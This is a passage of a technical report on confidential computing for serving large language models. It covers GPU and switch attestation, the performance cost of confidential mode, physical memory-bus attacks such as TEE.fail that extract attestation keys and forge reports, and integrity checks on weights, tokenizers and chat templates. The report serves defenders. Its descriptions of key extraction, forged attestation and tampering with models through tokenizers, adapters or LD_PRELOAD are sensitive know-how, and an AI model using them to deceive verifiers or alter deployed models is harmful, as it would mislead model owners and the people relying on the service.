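Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request and returns an overall result and one for each GPU. In one of its examples, the first GPU passes and another fails because its driver and VBIOS versions do not match the manifests. The overall result is therefore a failure, and the relying party can use the individual results to decide which GPU to take out of service.

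The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request. An operator could pass by leaving out a GPU that would fail, so B's policy should also require eight reports with eight different device identities.

The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its NVLink traffic nor its main memory, so H100s have to go through the host to communicate securely. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, adds both kinds of encryption. *OpenPcc*, however, describes the H100's memory as encrypted. The policy should name the accepted GPU models, since confidential mode gives weaker protection on an H100 than on a B200.

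In servers with many GPUs, traffic also passes through switch chips. NVIDIA's *Attestation API V3* has separate calls for attesting GPUs and switches, so a successful GPU check does not cover the switches. NVIDIA's GPU results can include each GPU's connections to switches, which a verifier could compare with the attested switches to check the wiring. Intel's sample results do not include this optional entry.

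Remote attestation can now cover more of the hardware around the GPU. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for the NVLink 6 switch chip and several network cards. An IETF page shows that NVIDIA's public reference values include switches and network cards as well as GPUs.

Birkholz and colleagues call a machine like B a composite device. One part, the lead attester, collects evidence from the other parts and adds evidence about the overall layout. In B, the lead attester would be the confidential VM.

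If a model is spread over several servers, each server needs its own attestation, and the traffic between them needs protection, which can slow it down. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and a network card, so the data has to go through the processors at both ends.

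### Passports and background checks

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to get the result to the relying party, the party that will act on it. In the passport model, B sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to relying parties. In the background-check model, B sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the result.

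The passport model suits a service with many users because one check can serve all of them. *OpenPcc* uses this model, with a gateway that stores a signed result for each machine and gives it to clients until it expires after about five minutes. Clients judge the result's age by their own clocks and do not send their own nonce. A hospital could therefore accept a result that was correct four minutes ago for a machine that would now fail the check.

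The background-check model seems better for releasing B's decryption key. The release happens only when B starts, and a mistake could expose the owner's weights, so it is worth demanding a new nonce and the latest policy each time. One disadvantage is that the verifier must be available at that moment. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service is slow, the nonce may expire before the check is complete. Another is that detailed evidence about the machine passes through the relying party, and the operator may prefer to keep it private.

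B can use both models at once, with a background check for the key broker and passports for its users.

### What a correct measurement leaves out

Load-time attestation shows which software B started with, but that software may have a security flaw. Asad and colleagues say that C8s does not address attacks that use application bugs, because an attacker can exploit these bugs inside a TEE. A vulnerable serving program passes attestation as long as its hash is on the approved list, so the owner has to remove old versions from the list as well as add new ones.

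The state of the machine can also change after loading. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across a cluster. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command session with root privileges inside a running confidential VM and read sensitive data there. The intrusion doesn't change the boot measurements, so even repeated attestation would not reveal it unless something recorded it in a register. Their design releases keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. *OpenPcc* instead removes remote login and the command shell from the image. In either case, someone has to examine the image for such entry points before approving it.

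Finally, the approved code may be harmful, like the serving program in the earlier example that copies every prompt to a log. B would pass every check described so far, so preventing this harm depends on how the owner reviews and approves software.

### Attestation while the program runs

Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tried in *WarpGuard* (2026) to attest what a program does after it has loaded. They were concerned with attackers who use malicious input to overwrite a return address, which records where a program should continue after finishing a function. The program then jumps to a place the attacker has chosen. Its stored code is unchanged, so its hash still matches that of the approved code.

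WarpGuard is a form of control-flow attestation. Before a program runs, WarpGuard maps the jumps that the code permits and adds instructions to record the path the program takes. A verifier then compares the recorded path with the map. A GPU may run thousands of threads at once, in groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction together, so recording one thread per warp cuts the data recorded by a factor of up to 32.

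Whenever the processor launches a program on the GPU, WarpGuard also records the program's hash, its launch settings and the point in the processor's code that launched it. A policy lists the GPU programs that each point may launch. A hash check alone would accept any approved program at any point, so an attacker could replace a robot's obstacle detector with another approved model that usually reports no obstacle.

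Lindenmeier and colleagues tested the prototype against a known attack that makes a GPU program run a function it should never reach, so the program adds 10 to a number instead of 1. The function was part of the approved program, so a check of which blocks of code had run found nothing wrong, but a check of the jumps between blocks detected the attack.

The other defences are less well tested. The prototype prints a list of launches for a person to compare with the policy, and it collects the records from the main processor without verifying them. The paper argues that WarpGuard would detect attacks on the boundary between the processor and the GPU, but reports no experiment testing this.

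On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, eight image-processing models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard recorded only function calls on the GPU, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it recorded every block of code. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording instructions, so dedicated hardware might reduce it considerably.

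Even a factor of 1.9 would nearly double the number of GPUs that B needs. WarpGuard also assumes that the operating system and GPU driver can be trusted, and it does not cover GPU programs that a framework such as PyTorch generates while running. Nor does it cover attacks that change only data on the GPU, which would include altering the weights in memory. Confidential mode may also be an obstacle, since Asad and Grunseid found that it disables NVIDIA's GPU tracing to keep protected data from leaking through the profiler.

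### What confidential computing costs

Reported throughput losses from running a model in confidential mode range from almost none to more than half. All the tests in this table used Intel TDX and compared runs with and without protection.

| Test | GPUs | Model and task | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned software | About 3% |
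| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | The same | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, ten mixes of input and output length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
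| *OpenPcc* | 1 H100 | Llama-3 8B | Median 3.8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 35–63% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential computing software, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Both have an interest in reporting small performance losses, although Asad and Grunseid also published the high figures. NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 98%" of normal performance comes from the better end of its own results. In its test with inputs and outputs of about 1,000 tokens each (tokens are the units of text that a model processes), performance fell by 2.0% to 7.5%.

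Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU does arithmetic almost as fast in confidential mode as outside it. Most of the delay occurs when commands or data cross an encrypted boundary.

With protection on, each piece of work that the processor submits to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. A language model generates one token at a time, and each step may involve many submissions, so the delays add up. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, a step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The software made about 185 submissions per step, which at 12.25 microseconds each would add 2.27 milliseconds, almost exactly the difference.

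Processing more requests together spreads this fixed overhead over more output. This is consistent with the results of Schambach and colleagues, who measured a loss of 63% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64. Software can also reduce the overhead by bundling the submissions. In an artificial test by Asad and Grunseid, bundling a whole step into one submission reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

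The loss of 34–39% on one B200 had a related cause. After each step, the serving software copies the new token back to the CPU. The GPU normally keeps working during the copy, but in confidential mode it had to wait. A software patch stopped the copying from holding up the GPU, which removed nearly all of the loss.

Encrypting the traffic between several GPUs also reduces performance. It lowered the bandwidth for direct transfers by about 11–18%. The GPUs exchange the most data while they read the prompt, so the percentage loss is smaller when the model writes a longer answer. In tests with 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The hospital should therefore expect a larger loss if it uses B to sort patient records into categories than if it uses B to write long reports.

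*OpenPcc* also measured the attestation itself, which Asad and Grunseid left out. One composite attestation took about 2.03 seconds, mostly in the vendors' tools and services, and the client's own checks took 1.5 milliseconds. If N requests share one attestation, the average cost per request is roughly

2,032 / N + 1.5 milliseconds.

That is about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and less than 4 milliseconds for 1,000. Across all its tests, the median delay before the first token rose by 6.73%. The increase was 29% for a single 32-token prompt and under 1% for the largest batch of long prompts.

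These percentages depend on what the protected version was compared with. The unprotected version in OpenPcc's test also sent its requests through the system's gateway, which was slow for large batches. With 64 requests of 1,024 tokens each, the gateway alone cut the speed of each answer from 63 to 26 tokens a second. Because both versions had this delay, protection accounted for a smaller share of the total time than it would have in a faster system.

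B would also take longer to start. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from the processor to a GPU at 3.5 to 10 GB a second in confidential mode and 51.6 GB a second without it. At those rates, loading the 140 GB model onto one GPU would take between 14 and 40 seconds instead of about 3.

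## What physical access does to attestation

The checks on B assume that the key the processor signs with has never left the processor. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that undermine this assumption. Each needs access to the inside of a server and cheap equipment placed between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Equipment | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
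| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A signing key, and forged reports that passed Intel's checks |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, to read or alter it |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |

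SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR5 is the newer of the two memory generations. The figures for WireTap come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The review also reports that WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. The cost of the Battering RAM device comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers built it with the University of Birmingham.

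TEE.fail matters most for B because it works against TDX. Intel's advisory *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6. In the paper *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered the key from machines with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's service gives. Withholding B's decryption key until the cloud company installs the latest updates therefore does not protect against this attack. Earlier work had put the price of the equipment at around $170,000, which made the attack seem feasible only for very wealthy attackers.

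With an Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any SGX or TDX report on an unprotected machine. They then tested dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX machines, and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while their workloads ran outside any TEE. The attack required no flaw in the GPU, because a forged quote can falsely attest to the VM software that is supposed to tie the GPU's report to the server.

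### A genuine signature from a false machine

Suppose someone buys a second-hand TDX server, recovers its attestation key at home and contacts B's key broker, claiming to be B. The forger uses the key to sign a report containing the broker's nonce and B's approved measurements. The certificates lead back to Intel, and the attestation key is not on the revocation list because nobody knows it has leaked. The broker therefore releases the key that decrypts the 140 GB model. The same forgery could lead the hospital to encrypt its prompts for the forger.

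The forger never went near B's building. A key extracted from one comparable server can make false machines look genuine from anywhere, so B's risk depends partly on the least physically secure server of that kind in the world. A valid signature still shows that a key certified by Intel signed the report, but it no longer shows that the key is inside the chip.

But the forger cannot choose the chip's identity. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that the vendor's certificate ties a stolen key to the identifier of the chip it came from. A broker that knows which processors belong to B would see an unfamiliar identifier and refuse.

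Recognising the machine helps much less in C. The model owner can check that a report matches the processor it shipped to the customer, but the customer can open that processor and could copy its key. A report signed with the copied key could be identical to one signed by the intact chip. If the owner keeps one list for both deployments, the customer in C could also use the copied key to impersonate B, so each deployment needs its own list.

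### The vendors' position and the critics' reply

Intel repeated in its advisory that attacks of this type are out of scope. In an earlier notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It added that relying parties should understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, since its published threat model for SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks. It gave the same answer to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

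Critics reply that few people describe the products this way. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that more than a dozen organisations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances. HD Moore, a security researcher, was surprised that the vendors would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Chuang and colleagues write that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, even though many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator.

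The vendors did exclude physical attacks in their published threat models, but the critics are right that many customers thought they were buying protection against them. Classification should follow the published threat model. If a supplier promises protection "even from the operator" and the operator can open the case, the chip vendor doesn't support that promise, so it needs separate evidence.

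Meta told Ars Technica that WhatsApp's use of SEV-SNP includes measures that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD hardware. A deployment can be protected against impersonation and still be exposed to secret extraction.

### Attacks without physical access

Two attacks published in 2026 got similar results on AMD processors through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious cloud host read and write a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation report. Its discoverers reported a 100% success rate.

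B uses Intel processors, so neither attack applies to it directly. But if its owner moved it to AMD machines, a cloud administrator might be able to forge B's evidence without entering the building. The owner would have to find out which processor generations are affected and which fixes are available before relying on the site's guards.

Vendors sometimes address attacks that their threat models exclude. Starting in December 2025, AMD released firmware updates as an extra layer of defence against another attack that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. TEE.fail is harder to fix because the weakness is in the memory encryption hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) cannot change it.

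### Guarded sites

Months before the attacks, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argued that the vendors' exclusions leave users depending on where a machine is kept. For B, that is a large cloud company's data centre. According to the Ritual engineer's review, a Google site has armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. These measures make it unlikely that a stranger with a briefcase of equipment would get in.

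An employee who already has access is more worrying, since 15 minutes may be enough for an attack. *Proof of Cloud* assumes that the cloud company would not attack its own hardware, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. That assumption seems reasonable for ordinary theft but weaker against a state, which might order the company to cooperate and forbid it to tell customers. The review treats this as a limit of any scheme that relies on the operator.

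The guards in C work for the hospital, so they protect the machine from burglars but don't protect the model owner from the hospital. Moving the machine to a third company's building would make custody in C much like custody in B, but it would remove some of the reason for installing the model on the hospital's premises.

### Lists of known chips

A guarded building helps a remote relying party only if the attestation evidence is tied to a machine inside it. The simplest way to make that connection is with a signed list of the processors in the building.

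In Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, the cloud company reads an identifier from each server and signs a statement that the platform belongs to a named owner for a stated period. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence and, if they match, adds the owner's name to its result. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out the format, and Intel has published open-source tools to create and check the statements.

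The details affect how much the endorsement is worth:

- The relying party has to decide whose signature to accept. The signer may also be someone other than the owner, for instance a company that sets up machines on the owner's behalf.
- The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's tool gives each one a default life of five years, so a server sold after two could carry its old owner's name for another three.
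- A factory reset gives the platform a new identifier, which makes the old endorsements useless. Bronk and colleagues recommend one whenever ownership changes, and shorter validity periods in general.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor works similarly but covers AMD and Arm processors as well as Intel's. Any organisation can issue certificates for its own chips and publish a list of the ones it has revoked, without waiting for the vendor. In tests, the extra check added about 5 milliseconds to verifying a TDX or SGX report. The Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

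According to the Ritual engineer's review, only some cloud companies include a signature from the operator in their attestation evidence. Amazon's Nitro system and Microsoft Azure do. Google's ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines did not at the time of writing, though work on it was reportedly under way. The reviewer could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a TDX attestation that looked just like one from Google's data centre. OVH and OpenMetal, which rent out whole servers, had no such signature either.

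If the operator won't sign, outsiders can do so instead. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group separate from the paper of that name, keeps a registry of machines that its members have verified. At the time of the review, human witnesses checked each processor, which gives good evidence for a few servers but is slow for thousands.

For B, a list is probably the most useful addition to ordinary attestation. It stops the forger with the second-hand server and lets the hospital rely on the cloud company's signature without knowing each processor. The key broker's list should also include B's eight GPUs.

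Machines must be clean when they are added to a list. An attacker may have had access to a server before the cloud company bought it, and could already have copied its key. Sakurai suggests a factory reset when the machine enters service, and excludes from his threat model any attacker who can reach the organisation's own hardware. The customer in C is such an attacker, so a list there protects the model owner from outsiders who pretend to be C, but not from the customer.

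### Evidence of location

*Proof of Cloud* adds a second signature to the processor's quote. This signature comes from a TPM, a security chip on the server's circuit board, or from a virtual TPM run by the cloud company. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key. The verifier checks that both signatures describe the same boot, so that an operator cannot combine a TDX quote from a machine at home with a TPM quote from the cloud.

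The design's security argument assumes that an attacker cannot forge the processor's signature. TEE.fail makes such forgeries possible, so a relying party should also check the processor's identity. A TPM quote takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to figures Sakurai cites. This is slow compared with a list lookup, but the delay hardly matters for a key that B requests only when it starts.

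Network delay offers evidence that does not depend on a vendor or a cloud company's signature. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply that arrives after t seconds must have come from within

distance = ½ × t × 200,000 km.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses signal round-trip times to check the location of a rented B200 GPU. The tightest bound from a single measuring point came from a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which put the GPU within 79 km of that point. Together, 168 points placed it within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations in the test. A host can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster, so a quick reply is evidence that the machine is near, while a slow one proves little about its location.

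Alpay and Alpay also measure the GPU's memory delays from its different processing units, to stop a host from passing the question to a computer in the right place. The pattern of delays acts as a fingerprint. On an RTX 5090 it stayed almost unchanged through six hours of full load, and it distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 every time. Those are different products. Telling one B200 from another is harder, and for that they rely on earlier research.

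These measurements can support a claim about which country B is in. They are too coarse to show who has custody of it, because a circle with a radius of 44 km can contain both a guarded data centre and the forger's garage. In C, even an accurate location would only confirm that the machine is in the hospital, where the model owner's adversary works.

### Tamper detection and redesigned memory

Tamper protection and better memory encryption are the only remedies that defend against someone who legitimately has the machine, so only they could change C's class from the model owner's point of view.

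A seal on the case is the cheapest form of tamper detection. If an inspector visits once a month and the attack takes 15 minutes, the inspector may discover the theft up to a month after the weights are gone. A sensor that erases the keys when someone opens the case would be much better, if the customer cannot disable it first. The owner would want a laboratory to test this on the model of server actually used. For B, seals and sensors mainly help against the cloud company's own staff, and they also let the company show that a repair visit was only a repair.

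On current servers, the same data written to the same memory address always encrypts to the same form, so someone who watches the memory for long enough can learn from the repetition. Redesigned memory protection would remove this weakness. Intel's older SGX for personal computers avoided it, but according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A 140 GB model would not fit in 512 MB, which suggests why the old design is not a ready replacement.

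Intel already sells a partial improvement, a cryptographic integrity mode available on 5th-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. It stores a short check value with each piece of memory and uses it to detect many alterations. Intel says the mode can help against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel (2026) rates it as giving only partial secrecy against a physical attacker and no protection against replay, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of the data. The mode also does not address an attacker who only watches, as in TEE.fail.

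Software can also vary the data each time it writes to memory, though this takes extra storage. The method might be practical for a few keys. It would not protect Intel's own attestation key unless Intel changed the program that handles it, which the model owner cannot do.

Anyone buying servers for C now should assume that the servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. B's owner has the same chips but can reasonably rely on guards and a list while waiting for better chips.

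### Recording custody

The assessment should therefore record custody separately from the attestation result. It should list everyone who can open the machine, who vouches for this and since when, and which events cancel that assurance, such as a sale, a move or an unsupervised repair. "In a secure data centre" is too vague, because C's server room may be very secure against outsiders but still accessible to the customer.

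For B, the entry might consist of the cloud company's endorsement of each processor, an auditor's report on the site, and a record of factory resets. A model owner could then accept B as secure against outsiders and ordinary cloud administrators, but not against a state that can compel the cloud company.

C can produce an identical attestation report, but the model owner should still class its weights as unprotected from the customer. The hospital's assessment of C hardly changes, because the model owner has no access to the building.

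## Checking the weights and the serving image

B can have genuine processors, a guarded building and an approved boot image and still serve the wrong model. The server loads its weights from disk after the machine boots, so the boot measurements do not cover them. To confirm which model B is running, the owner needs a list of everything that determines its answers, a reference value for each item, and a way to include the actual values in the attestation evidence.

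### What has to stay fixed

If the list leaves something out, an attacker or a careless engineer can change it without failing any check.

| Component | What a change can do | How a check can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Shift the model's behaviour or add a backdoor | The check hashes only some of the files |
| Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) | Alter nearly every weight slightly | The engine rounds the weights after the check |
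| Adapters | Change behaviour through a small extra file | The main weights keep their digest |
| Tokenizer | Garble what the model reads and writes | The check covers only the weights |
| Chat template | Insert hidden instructions | The check covers only the weights |
| Inference engine | Copy prompts or compute different answers | The machine downloads the engine after boot |
| Configuration | Change how the model picks words, or load extra code | The host supplies settings when the program starts |
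| System prompt | Change the model's standing instructions | A database supplies the prompt with each request |

If someone swaps the tokenizer's entries for "increase" and "reduce", a model that advises a doctor to reduce a dose will print advice to increase it, even though the weights are unchanged.

Quantization is easy to miss because it can happen either before the weights are saved or when they are loaded. If the owner reduces the 140 GB model to 4 bits per weight and saves the result, the new files take up about 35 GB and have new hashes. But some engines can round the weights while loading the original files. Those files still match their reference value, so the list has to include the engine's quantization setting.

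Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security firm's review of the confidential VMs in which Meta runs AI features for WhatsApp, lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One involved environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. An attacker could use the variable LD_PRELOAD to make a program load a malicious library. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that attestation would still have succeeded while the malicious code ran inside and, for example, logged every message. Meta now restricts the characters that environment variables may contain and checks for dangerous variables such as this one. Trail of Bits concludes that, in general, a TEE should treat any data it loads as hostile unless the boot process has measured it.

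The audit also found that the servers stored models as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file, so an altered model could take over the server as well as give bad answers.

Trail of Bits also found that some of the system's digests did not preserve file structure. If a digest covers the contents of files but not their names and locations, someone may be able to rearrange the files without changing the digest. A manifest avoids this by listing the path and hash of every component, and a hash of the manifest identifies the whole set. The program that checks the manifest should also refuse any file it does not list, because otherwise an attacker could add an adapter.

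A manifest can include a hash of the system prompt instead of the text, so the prompt isn't revealed. According to NCC Group (2025), Cloudflare keeps transparency logs for the WhatsApp service that contain hashes of both the prompts and the TEE images. A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove entries without being detected.

### Signatures, verified images and encryption

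A signature, a read-only verified image and encryption all apply cryptography to the same files, but each protects against something different.

A signature shows who approved a file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard for signing models. The signer lists the hash of every file in the model, including the configuration and tokenizer, and signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model does not change. Signers can use company certificates, self-signed certificates or plain keys. They can also use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an identity confirmed by a login provider, so the signer has no long-term key to protect.

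A valid signature is of little use to someone who does not know who should have signed the model. In OpenSSF's podcast interview *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Maruseac points out that several Hugging Face accounts publish "Llama" models, but only one of those accounts belongs to Meta. An impostor could validly sign its own copy, so users who verify a Sigstore signature have to state which identity they expect.

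A signature also doesn't undo damage that came before it. Maruseac describes interns who sabotaged a colleague's training run by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model from which training later resumed. If the company had signed the finished model, it would have signed a damaged one. An attacker can also put back last year's model, whose signature is still valid, so the verifier needs a list of the versions the owner currently approves.

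NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its catalogue, and Kaggle, a site for sharing models, creates a signature when a user uploads one. Someone still has to check the signature when the model is loaded. Maruseac would like PyTorch and similar frameworks to do this automatically and to stop if verification fails, but he describes this as a future possibility.

A read-only verified image lets the system detect changes made after approval. Linux provides dm-verity for disk volumes and fs-verity for single files. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, the file system builds a hash tree for a file, makes the file read-only and then checks every read against the tree. If the data has changed, the read fails. This check does not show who approved the image. An attacker who can replace both the image and its expected hash can pass it, so the expected hash must come from something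 that the owner has signed or the processor has measured.

Encryption hides the weights but may not detect changes to them. Some ciphers combine the data with a keystream, a random-looking sequence of bits generated from the key:

encrypted data = data ⊕ keystream

Here ⊕ means flipping each bit of the data wherever the keystream has a 1. Flipping one bit of the encrypted file therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted file. The first bit of a 16-bit weight is its sign, so an attacker who knows the file's layout can turn 0.5 into −0.5 without knowing the key or the value. With disk encryption, a change usually scrambles a block of 16 bytes, or eight weights, when the file is decrypted. The system won't report an error unless it has a separate check.

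Authenticated encryption adds that check. It stores a short tag that depends on the key and the data, and decryption fails if the tag does not match. An attacker may still be able to get around the check by restoring an older encrypted copy along with its old tag, and anyone with the key can encrypt a different model with a valid tag.

The distinction matters for confidential VMs because the host controls their disks. Trail of Bits disclosed flaws in several confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, the usual Linux format for encrypted disks. Someone with access to the disks, which the administrators of B's cloud have, could read and modify confidential data.

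Encryption, signing and attestation work well together. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an experimental design in which the model's owner encrypts and signs a container image (a standard format for distributing software) that holds the weights, and an attested TEE decrypts it. B needs all three protections. D has no use for encryption, but signing and attestation would still help its host detect tampering.

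### A hash tree for 140 GB

A single hash of all the weights can identify the model, but checking it means reading all 140 GB. A hash tree lets a computer check one small piece at a time.

The computer divides the weights into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) and hashes each one with SHA-256. These hashes are the leaves of a hash tree. Each is 32 bytes long, so 128 of them fit into another 4 KiB block. The computer hashes those blocks, packs the results into new blocks and repeats this until only one block is left. The hash of that block is the root hash, which can serve as the weight digest.

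| Level | Number of 4 KiB blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| First level of hashes | 267,029 |
| Second level | 2,087 |
| Third level | 17 |
| Top | 1 |

The four levels of hash blocks take up 1.1 GB, or about 0.8% of the size of the weights.

To check one block of weights, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored leaf. It then hashes the block containing that leaf, compares the result with the entry one level up, and continues to the root. That takes five hashes. The computer can keep checked hash blocks in memory, so reading the next block of weights usually takes only one hash.

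Only the 32-byte root hash needs protection. The hash tree can be stored on the same untrusted disk as the weights, because a change to any block of weights changes one hash at every level, including the root.

### Hashing at start-up or checking on read

The owner can have the server hash all the weights before it answers any requests, or use a verified image and check each block as the server reads it. Both methods check every byte if the server loads the whole model once. Hashing at start-up gives one result before the service opens, but with checks on read, corruption in a rarely used adapter may go unnoticed until someone requests that adapter weeks later.

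Hashing at start-up takes time. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports about 27 seconds to hash Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model. At that rate, B's 140 GB would take a little over four minutes. That delay is tolerable if B starts once a month, but much less so if the operator adds servers whenever demand rises.

Hashing the files before loading them can also let them change between the check and their use. Suppose the server hashes the files, finds that they match and then reads them again to load the model. A host that controls the disk can supply the approved files the first time and altered ones the second. To prevent this, the server has to hash the copy in protected memory that it will use. Checks on read avoid the problem because the program receives the same data that passed the check.

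Two papers from 2025 move the hashing to the GPU, which can hash many blocks at once. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) checks the model after it has reached GPU memory. Each GPU thread hashes one 8 KiB block, and further threads combine the hashes into a tree. A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tested three ways to hash them. Copying all the layers into one continuous area first was fast but required memory for a second copy of the model. Hashing each layer separately was usually slower, though the separate digests can show which layers have changed. Hashing the layers in place was usually fastest and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the largest model.

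That model was GPT2-XL, at 8.6 GB, and an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash it. The in-place method was 11 to 269 times faster, depending on the model and the hash function. The largest gain came with GPT2-XL and SHA3, which implies a time of about a tenth of a second or less. The advantage was much smaller with SHA-256, for which many processors have special instructions.

If the best speed held for B's model, hashing it would take less than two seconds. The transfer to the GPU in confidential mode would take 14 to 40 seconds, so the check would add little to the loading time. This is a large extrapolation from 8.6 GB, and Gan and Ghodsi did not test the check in confidential mode. They also assume that whoever runs the check is honest, but a customer of B cannot assume that about the host.

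Spoczynski and Melara (2025), of Intel, address larger models in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. Their design splits a model that does not fit in GPU memory into chunks. The GPU hashes the chunks one at a time, freeing the memory after each, and then builds a tree from the hashes. They state that the time to check a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds, which is less informative than Gan and Ghodsi's measurements of particular models. The design's hardware attestation depends on Intel's TDX Connect, which extends a TDX machine's protection to devices such as GPUs. They treat TDX Connect as future work.

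The paper's goal is to close the gap between checking a model file and using it, but its sample PyTorch code does not. The code reads the file and hashes it on the GPU, then loads it from disk a second time. If the caller supplies no signing keys, the code also marks the file as verified without comparing its hash with anything. These faults would be easy to fix, but they show why someone has to read the checking code.

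The same weights also produce different digests under a SHA-256 file hash, a root hash over 4 KiB disk blocks and Sentry's root hash over 8 KiB blocks of GPU memory. The owner has to choose one method for the reference value or publish a signed statement that links the digests.

### Putting the digest into the attestation

The digest is useful to a distant party only if it reaches that party in evidence the host cannot forge. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes a method for a server whose code is public and whose weights are secret:

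1. While the confidential VM starts, it measures the server program.
2. The server loads the weights and computes their digest.
3. The server puts the digest into a field that the processor signs, or records it in a register such as RTMR3.
4. The verifier confirms that the server program is the approved one, and then compares the digest with its reference value.

The signed field in a TDX report holds only 64 bytes, so the server can add the weight digest to the hash that already covers the nonce and the public key:

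SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key ‖ weight digest)

The processor signs whatever the server puts in that field and does not check that it describes the weights. A malicious server could load one model and report the digest of another, but its own measurement would differ from the approved one, so the verifier would reject it in step 4. The signature gives no protection if the approved server has a flaw. For example, the server might hash the main weights correctly but later accept an adapter through its administration interface without recording it. Every report after that would give the correct digest of the main weights but omit the adapter.

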